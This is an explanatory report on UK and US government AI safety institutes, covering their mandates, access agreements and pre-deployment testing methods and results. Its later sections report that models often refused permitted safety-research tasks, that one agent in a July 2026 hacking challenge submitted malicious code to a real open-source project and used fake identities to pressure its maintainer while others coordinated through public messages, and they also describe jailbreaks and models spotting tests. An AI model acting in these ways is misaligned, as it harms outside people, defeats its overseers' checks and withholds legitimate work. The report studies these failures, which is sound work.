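# Government safety institutes and AI developers: joint evaluation, independence and outside verification

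## What are government AI safety institutes, and why do they work with AI companies?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, officially CAISSI since autumn 2026).

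Both institutes test models from frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They often test a model before the company releases it to the public, which is called pre-deployment testing. Neither institute can make a company take part.

### Evaluations and who runs them

An evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully, such as filters and training to refuse certain requests. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the UK body, the British government set out four areas for its first evaluations:

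- dual-use capabilities, such as whether a model would help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon
- effects on society, including manipulation, bias and harm to democratic debate
- the strength of safeguards and security against a determined attacker
- loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene

In the same paper, the government defines an evaluation as a way to learn about a model. An evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release. Someone other than the evaluator decides what to do with the results.

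Most evaluations take place inside the companies. A developer's own staff know the model best and can test it throughout training. The company then publishes a selection of the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. In 2023 the department complained that these self-reports followed no common standard of quality and that nobody outside the companies could verify them.

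A developer can also hire an outside firm or non-profit. These testers have no product to launch, but the company chooses and pays them, and it can hire someone else next time. Taxpayers fund a public institute and its staff answer to a government, which is why the department could promise evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", though that promise does not cover political pressure. People in the field use "third-party evaluator" for both hired firms and public institutes, so it is hard to tell from the phrase alone who paid.

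### Origins, names and mandates

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Later that year the leading companies pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems. In November the government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology specified that the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or bear responsibility for release decisions.

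In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its work has also shifted somewhat. The 2023 plan included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, but neither is among the examples of research on the institute's 2026 website. Those examples include cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence, and how to control AI systems that are "somewhat misaligned", meaning they do not reliably behave as their makers intend.

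The Biden administration created a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute. On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he said that the centre would hold systems to national security standards but that standards would no longer limit innovators.

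The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the new mandate. CAISI is to be the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks". The statement's examples of these risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control, which is one of the four British priorities. CAISI also assesses foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last duty is in tension with the testing, since a serious finding about an American model could give a foreign regulator an argument for regulating it.

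The centre's latest change of name reflects a change in federal terminology more than any change in the centre itself. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that on 29 September 2026 the president made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. CAISI became CAISSI, and its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

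The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models. It can therefore demand information about a model, or access to it, whereas the UK and US bodies have to ask. Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link these bodies in an international network, through which they compare methods and run joint exercises. Membership gives an institute no authority over any company. The UK and US bodies also share research and model testing under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that is normally non-binding.

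### Staff, money and legal power

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, but its institute, CAISI, is much smaller than Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

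Published figures for the American budget differ because the higher one includes a temporary loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer gives about $15 million and puts British funding at almost six times that. Congress appropriates $10 million a year, and CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, which adds $5 million a year for two years. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to what CAISI can count on from year to year. Both comparisons with Britain roughly hold. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million equals $161 million, the British £66 million is worth roughly $89 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and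 8.9 times $10 million.

The gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, so it cannot be added directly to the annual figure. But even if spread over four years, it would be about $40 million a year, well over twice CAISI's whole budget.

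Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee approved it in June 2026. The sum is modest because, according to Transformer, House rules stop a bill from authorising more than the appropriations committee's ceiling, in this case $20 million. An unintroduced draft of a larger AI bill included $100 million. The legal footing may matter more than the money, because an office that exists only by executive decision is easy to rename, redirect or leave without a permanent head, and all three happened to CAISI within eighteen months.

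Neither institute has any power over companies. UK AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law. Ministers have so far declined to fill this gap. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests because Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A week earlier the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had spoken with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) uses the language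 of request, saying that he "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's expertise.

In the United States, the government has power over AI models, but its safety institute, CAISI, does not. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the model days earlier, but according to Transformer its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to consider CAISI's findings.

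### What the institutes need from the companies

The most obvious reason safety institutes work with AI companies is to get access to their models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run and test them. CAISI needed no permission from the Chinese company Z.ai to assess its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. But the leading American companies don't publish the weights of their best models, so an institute can test one before release only if the developer gives it access.

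Computing power also limits what institutes can test. Evaluations of AI agents can take thousands of long runs. Large public computers, of which the UK has several, help with an institute's own research and with open-weight models, but they help little with a closed model, which normally runs on machines its developer controls. To test a closed model, an institute depends on the company for enough usage as well as for access.

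The institutes also need to know how the company built the model. It is much harder to show that a model can't do something dangerous than to show that it can, because a poor result may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools, or had too little time. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called this problem, in which evaluators underestimate a system, the "evaluation-capability gap". The developer's engineers know what the model learned in training, which methods bring out its best performance, and how its layers of safeguards fit together. For this reason, the founding paper included plans for companies to share expertise and lend staff, and UK AISI now counts "privileged access to their development approaches" among its resources. Many of the institutes' senior technical staff come from the same companies. UK AISI's research leaders include people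 who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models.

### What the companies get in return

Companies seldom explain in full why they work with governments, so some of their motives have to be inferred. The best-documented motive is access to expertise they lack. To judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator needs to know which steps are hard and which details are missing, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The British government gave this reason in 2023 when it argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. UK AISI draws on the defence and intelligence community for its work. CAISI differs somewhat in that the evaluations it leads are unclassified, but its mandate includes working with the Departments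 of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests.

The institutes also help companies find vulnerabilities in their models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. A company would much rather have a government tester find a hole in its safeguards before launch than have a criminal find it afterwards. It can also tell customers and legislators that a public body has examined the model, which carries more weight than its own assurance. The company risks little in gaining this credibility, since the institute issues no verdict and cannot stop the release.

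Another reason for companies to cooperate is the hope of avoiding stricter rules. Voluntary testing lets a company argue that compulsory testing is unnecessary, and a government that prefers light regulation has reason to agree. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without saying how anyone would monitor it. ABC News reported that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may want a competent public tester, or it may prefer a friendly federal office to a regulator with enforcement powers. Either motive could explain the lobbying, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

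### The problem of consent

An institute set up to check a company needs that company's consent, which the company can withdraw. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cited reports that the two companies would not give UK AISI their new models to test, which for Anthropic was the second such refusal in a month. By 12 October, the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Had the refusal lasted longer, British law would not have required the companies to end it. Each time institute staff find something embarrassing, they have to consider how publishing it might affect their next request for access.

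## How does a government institute test a model before release?

Before a test begins, the company and the institute agree on terms, the institute chooses which risks to examine, and the company provides some form of access to the model. The institute runs its tests and tells the company the results. The company decides how to respond, and the institute may publish its results. Two tests from late 2024 illustrate nearly every step. UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are now far less capable than the best models, but the institutes described their methods in detail.

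### The agreement

The company and the government must both agree to testing before release. British testing began with a political understanding at the Bletchley summit in 2023, after which the AI Security Institute reported "real engagement from the leading companies". The United States used written agreements. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each gave US AISI access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

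The Trump administration later renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the older partnerships now reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to the news site Axios that work with Anthropic and OpenAI was continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

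By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements cover testing before and after release and support work in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

Little else about the terms is public. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that a NIST spokesperson refused to share the memoranda, citing "commercial sensitivities". Neither the original memoranda nor the renegotiated ones appear to have been published since. Outsiders therefore don't know how much notice a company must give before a release, how long access lasts, or whether the company can review or block a publication.

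NIST's published *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* covers a different programme, in which outside organisations submit AI dialogue systems for exploratory research. It rules out testing for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". A similar clause in the frontier agreements would limit what the government could do with a worrying result, but outsiders cannot check whether those agreements contain one.

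The White House has been no more open about a separate voluntary testing framework. The framework stems from a June 2026 executive order that, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), provides for government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The administration later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

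### The choice of risks

The institute chooses what to test for, within the mandate that its government sets. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the approach of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and predicted a model's performance partly from the computing power used to train it. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other dangerous systems. It favoured risks with the greatest potential for harm, those where government has special expertise, and those that other testers were not already covering.

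An evaluation should start from a specific route to harm. Staff work out who might misuse the model, what that person lacks, and which step the model could help with. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the test prompts should resemble an inexperienced person's, and staff can take them from recorded conversations with such users. Testing the harmful act is often too dangerous, so evaluators use a safer task that requires similar skills. They then need evidence that success at the safer task indicates the dangerous ability. Tests also need broad coverage, because UK AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly between areas of cybersecurity. A low score in one area therefore doesn't show that the model is weak in others.

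The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They tested o1 only on the first three. They probably left out safeguards because OpenAI supplied a version without all the protections planned for the public release, so attacks on its safeguards would have revealed little about the finished product. If so, OpenAI's choice of version limited which risks the institutes tested.

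### The form of access

The developer decides what access to give, though an institute can ask for more. Testers who can only query the model send it prompts and read its answers, much as a customer would. If the model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, they know that this version can provide dangerous help. If it refuses, they can't tell whether it is unable to give the instructions, because a cleverer prompt might still produce them.

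A version with reduced safeguards helps to separate those two possibilities. UK AISI wants access to a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the model meant for release. It also wants to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular kind of task). Testing the helpful-only model gives evaluators a better estimate of what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards. They can then compare it with the release version to judge how much protection the safeguards add. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so it is unclear how often they did not.

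Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators who can read it may discover why a model failed a task, for example whether it didn't know the chemistry or only made a mistake in a computer command that a human user could easily correct. The reasoning may also show that the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. But it can leave out whatever actually determined the answer, so it may look innocent even when the model is misbehaving.

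Evaluators with access to a model's internals can examine its weights and the numerical activity inside it while it works. They can look for signs of something the model doesn't write down, such as recognition that it is being tested, and then alter the activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This can support a specific conclusion about how the model produced an answer, but it can't yet produce a complete list of what the model can do.

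An institute needs company documents to answer some questions, because prompting a model won't reliably reveal what data the company used, what its own tests found, or which filters it will run after release. UK AISI asks for the results of the company's internal evaluations and for regular technical discussions with its staff before and during testing. If the company got much higher scores on similar tasks than the institute did, the institute has probably failed to bring out the model's full ability. Internal records also let an evaluator, especially an outsider with employee-like access, check whether a safety claim matches the evidence behind it. NIST's May 2026 announcement mentions neither model internals nor internal documents.

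A company that records an institute's test questions could learn how the institute tests models or, even by accident, train a later model on the answers. UK AISI has therefore sought guarantees that companies will not log its queries.

### The test period

The company largely controls how much time there is, because it sets the release date and chooses when to hand over the model. The institute decides how to use that time. In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three levels of testing:

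- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. They cover many areas, but with low accuracy.
- If these suggest a significant jump in a dangerous ability, staff spend one to two weeks adjusting prompts and tools by hand, developing new attacks and examining individual successes and failures.
- The most serious cases get several weeks of work from outside specialists or in-house experts. This can include a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the AI model and with existing tools such as internet search.

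The weak point is using quick automated tests to decide whether to run slower, more careful ones. If a quick test misses a danger, the institute won't run the slower test that might have found it. UK AISI said it was an open question how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones.

To save time, institute staff do as much as possible before they get access to the model. They write down the methods, the scoring rules and the form of the claims they expect to make, and reviewers approve the experiments and a draft report. This practice, called preregistration, also makes it harder to change the definition of success after seeing the results. Staff can finish the prompts only after access begins, because the prompts depend on the model.

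US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that their staff first ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results for faults that might be holding it back. They corrected prompts and test environments, then ran the full set and reviewed the results. Separate practice tasks matter because evaluators who adjust their prompts on the final questions can inflate the score.

The early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Problems remained after the full run, so staff returned to the practice tasks, made more corrections and ran everything again.

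In many of the tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools, and the model proposed an action, such as a computer command. The software carried out the command in an isolated virtual environment and sent back the result, and this repeated until the model succeeded or reached a limit. For its cyber test of o1, US AISI used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, in which the contestant exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were.

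The main scores come from the technical reports and two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figure in brackets is the best score among the older models the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
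| UK AISI: "apprentice" level cyber challenges | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| US AISI: improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

One cell has two figures because the technical report on o1 gives 46% and NIST's summary gives 36%, with no explanation of the difference.

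Small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a difference between models. The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the spread of scores across tasks divided by roughly the square root of the number of tasks. For a 45% success rate on 40 tasks, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so o1's ten-point lead on the public cyber challenges could partly reflect which challenges were included. Stronger evidence comes from the individual challenges, where o1 solved every one that any comparison model solved, plus three on cryptography that none of them did. In the Sonnet tests, the institutes deliberately tuned their agent software mainly for the two Claude models to avoid underestimating a new danger, and this may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage.

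The safeguard results were clearer. US AISI attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and most of them worked. UK AISI added its own jailbreaks and could routinely get past the safeguards in the version it tested.

### Why a short test cannot rule out a danger

A single success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but a run of failures may only reflect the limits of the test. One such limit is the number of attempts. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, testers who make ten attempts will see no success about 60% of the time, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with a probability above 99%. On US AISI's cyber challenges, o1 solved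 an average of 35% of tasks on a single attempt, but solved 45% at least once in ten attempts.

A model may perform better with better tools, which repeating the same test won't reveal. Without external tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below human experts in nearly all the areas of biology that US AISI tested. With bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. If the testers had stopped after the first result, they would have reported a limitation that a user could remove by installing software. Similarly, o1 scored 50% in software engineering, against 67% for the best comparison model, but the institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

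A limit on computing power can also hide abilities. The two institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user could afford many more attempts or much longer ones. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. The two institutes also had little time for testing, and both 2024 reports predicted that users would find better techniques after release.

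Positive findings also have limits. A model that solves a competition puzzle may not be able to attack a defended company, and a jailbreak that works on an early version may fail on the final one. UK AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Still, a positive result gives the company something definite to investigate, while a negative result mainly reflects how hard the testers tried. The institutes wrote in both reports that their results did not indicate whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

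### Feedback and the developer's response

The institute decides which findings to share with the company, which then decides how to respond. In 2024 the two institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before each model's release. Detailed feedback makes a weakness easier to fix, but it also reveals more about the institute's private tests, which become less useful if developers know them. UK AISI was still working out how much to share and how to handle findings that involved national security.

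A company can fix the weakness, add a filter, delay the model or release it unchanged. NIST's summary of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test doesn't mention any change by Anthropic, even though most of the jailbreaks worked. Readers can't tell whether the company fixed some of the problems, relied on other protections, or judged the risk acceptable.

Developers' later responses to test findings were easier to see. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described concrete security improvements from CAISI's work with UK AISI. The details were in the companies' own blog posts, so the companies chose which repairs to describe to the public.

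### Publication

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November. For o1, the gap was 13 days, from 5 to 18 December. At release, customers knew less than the developer about the institutes' findings. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) said that both institutes had tested a version of the model, but that the evaluations were "not included in this report".

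The institutes evidently had some control over what to publish, because US AISI published its biology results for both models and UK AISI withheld its own. UK AISI also kept some of its methods private, including 32 of its 47 cyber challenges, which were developed for testing. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can do in biology might help an attacker, and a published challenge can end up in the next model's training data. But it also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests. NIST's May 2026 announcement was much less informative than the 2024 reports, as it gave the number of CAISI's evaluations but not the models or the results.

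### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 the American and British institutes tested the same models in parallel. In September 2026 the companies reportedly refused to give UK AISI new models after the White House asked that the US government test them first. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and reported that Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. A senior official defended the policy to Politico on the grounds that "they're American companies". The timing left little room for a British test before release. Kelly noted that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before the request became public.

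The administration has since reversed the decision, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But the episode shows that a company's consent may not be enough for Britain to test an American model if Washington objects.

A test shortly before release may also come too late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that risks were now emerging while companies were still developing their models. In 2024, UK AISI had suggested testing at intervals, including during training if a model overtook the best existing ones. It was also considering doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one to be released. This would give evaluators more time, but they would have to show that the two models were similar enough. Either approach would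 require access to unfinished models, which would also depend on developers' agreement because UK AISI is not seeking to make any of its recommended practices compulsory.

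## What have the tests found, and have they changed any decisions?

Institute staff have repeatedly found ways past the safeguards of the most capable models, and developers say they have fixed flaws as a result. It is much harder to find a case where an institute's results delayed a release or settled a government's decision. In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models offline, but it acted on a warning from Amazon, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence.

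### Safeguards, capabilities and behaviour

Getting past the best safeguards takes far more work than it did in 2024, when most publicly available jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences and had found some narrower jailbreaks, but no universal jailbreak that works on almost any forbidden request. In February, UK AISI developed a new form of attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Until then, closed models had been difficult to jailbreak because attackers couldn't see their internal parameters.

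Testers tend to try variations on ideas they already have, so 198,000 failed attempts are weaker evidence that a defence works than 198,000 independent tests would be. One new idea can get past a defence that stopped all the earlier attempts.

The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list findings from UK AISI but none from CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at this work, which may be true, given its larger staff. But CAISI may have found more than outsiders can see, since a company chooses what to put in its system card and can't print a classified finding, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments.

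The institutes are struggling to keep their tests of dangerous capabilities hard enough for the models. UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in the Mythos family, on simulated networks, allowing it up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text usually a little shorter than a word). According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model performed better when allowed more tokens, and was still improving at the limit. The networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-defended organisation. UK AISI concluded that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

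METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem with Mythos 5. Before the model's release, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. The tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

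UK AISI also tests whether models misbehave when they have the opportunity, which it considers much harder to measure than what they can do. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* covers Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Staff set the models to work as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with such research. Both could tell a test from real use, so their good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

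### Flaws repaired

The best-documented effect of the tests is that developers have fixed flaws, but most of the documentation comes from the developers themselves. This is true of the security improvements that NIST reported in 2025 and of UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Only the developer knows everything it changed after an institute reported a flaw.

An institute could confirm a fix by attacking the final version again and publishing the result. It would need access to that version and enough time before release, and the developer controls both. Without a retest, readers can be fairly confident that the institute found a flaw, since the developer has little reason to invent one, but they have to rely on the developer's claim that the fix works.

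A working fix also covers only the flaws that someone has found. UK AISI tested Mythos and Fable, but Amazon's researchers still found another way past Fable's safeguards and reported it to the government within days of Fable's launch.

### The order against Mythos and Fable

Fable 5 is the general-use version of Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company told the government several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June 2026, and the government did not object. On 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on how Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

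On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Fortune (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with Anthropic, that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including some of its own employees. The company decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and had done so by 10 p.m., according to a later account in Fortune (2026).

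Anthropic said that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other available models, but officials thought it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and told the Washington Examiner that the research was narrow (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). The researchers had used known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted flaws.

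CAISI exists to answer questions like how much a bypass would help a real attacker, compared with what other models already offer. But according to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved. Its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Politico named officials from the White House, the Treasury and the top of the Commerce Department as taking part in the early discussions, but none from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

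CAISI may have had more influence on the decision to restore access, but there is little evidence for that either. Transformer credits Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). Nobody has published CAISI's results, so outsiders can't tell whether the results supported the order or contradicted it.

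Better technical evidence might not have changed the outcome, because officials had other complaints. Axios' *They screwed us* reported that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked this access without any threat. Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour an executive order on cybersecurity, while the company said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic might resolve the dispute simply by changing its attitude.

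### Other releases and government decisions

There is less information about GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, again with little involvement from CAISI, but does not explain the delay. UK AISI had found flaws in GPT-5.6, but no public evidence links them to the delay. The case does show that a government can delay a release under a voluntary system.

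A high risk rating is also not enough to stop a release. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 although it classed the model's cybersecurity capability as "critical". Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that UK AISI tested Astra in the week of its release. The test may have led to better safeguards, but Jones mentions no changes to the model or its release.

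In Britain, an institute's findings can reach ministers more directly. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence. Transformer concludes that UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does. The clearest public result is advice. After testing Mythos Preview, for example, the institute urged organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs. The government would probably have given this standard guidance anyway, but the test gave organisations a more concrete reason to follow it.

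### The July 2026 incident

The test that most clearly changed what people did was a hacking challenge that went wrong. UK AISI gave it to seven models in July 2026, using two simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker might achieve. One model, Mythos 5, went outside the challenge. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

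The institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. They found no real-world harm from the actions, but reported that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The following counts come from the institute's report and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The figures for the five other models were calculated by subtraction.

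| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these percentages don't reliably show how often either model would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. In some runs, the institute's instructions were also wrong and implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions.

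The clean record of the other five models doesn't prove much either. These models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 3% of runs would complete nine without misbehaving about three-quarters of the time.

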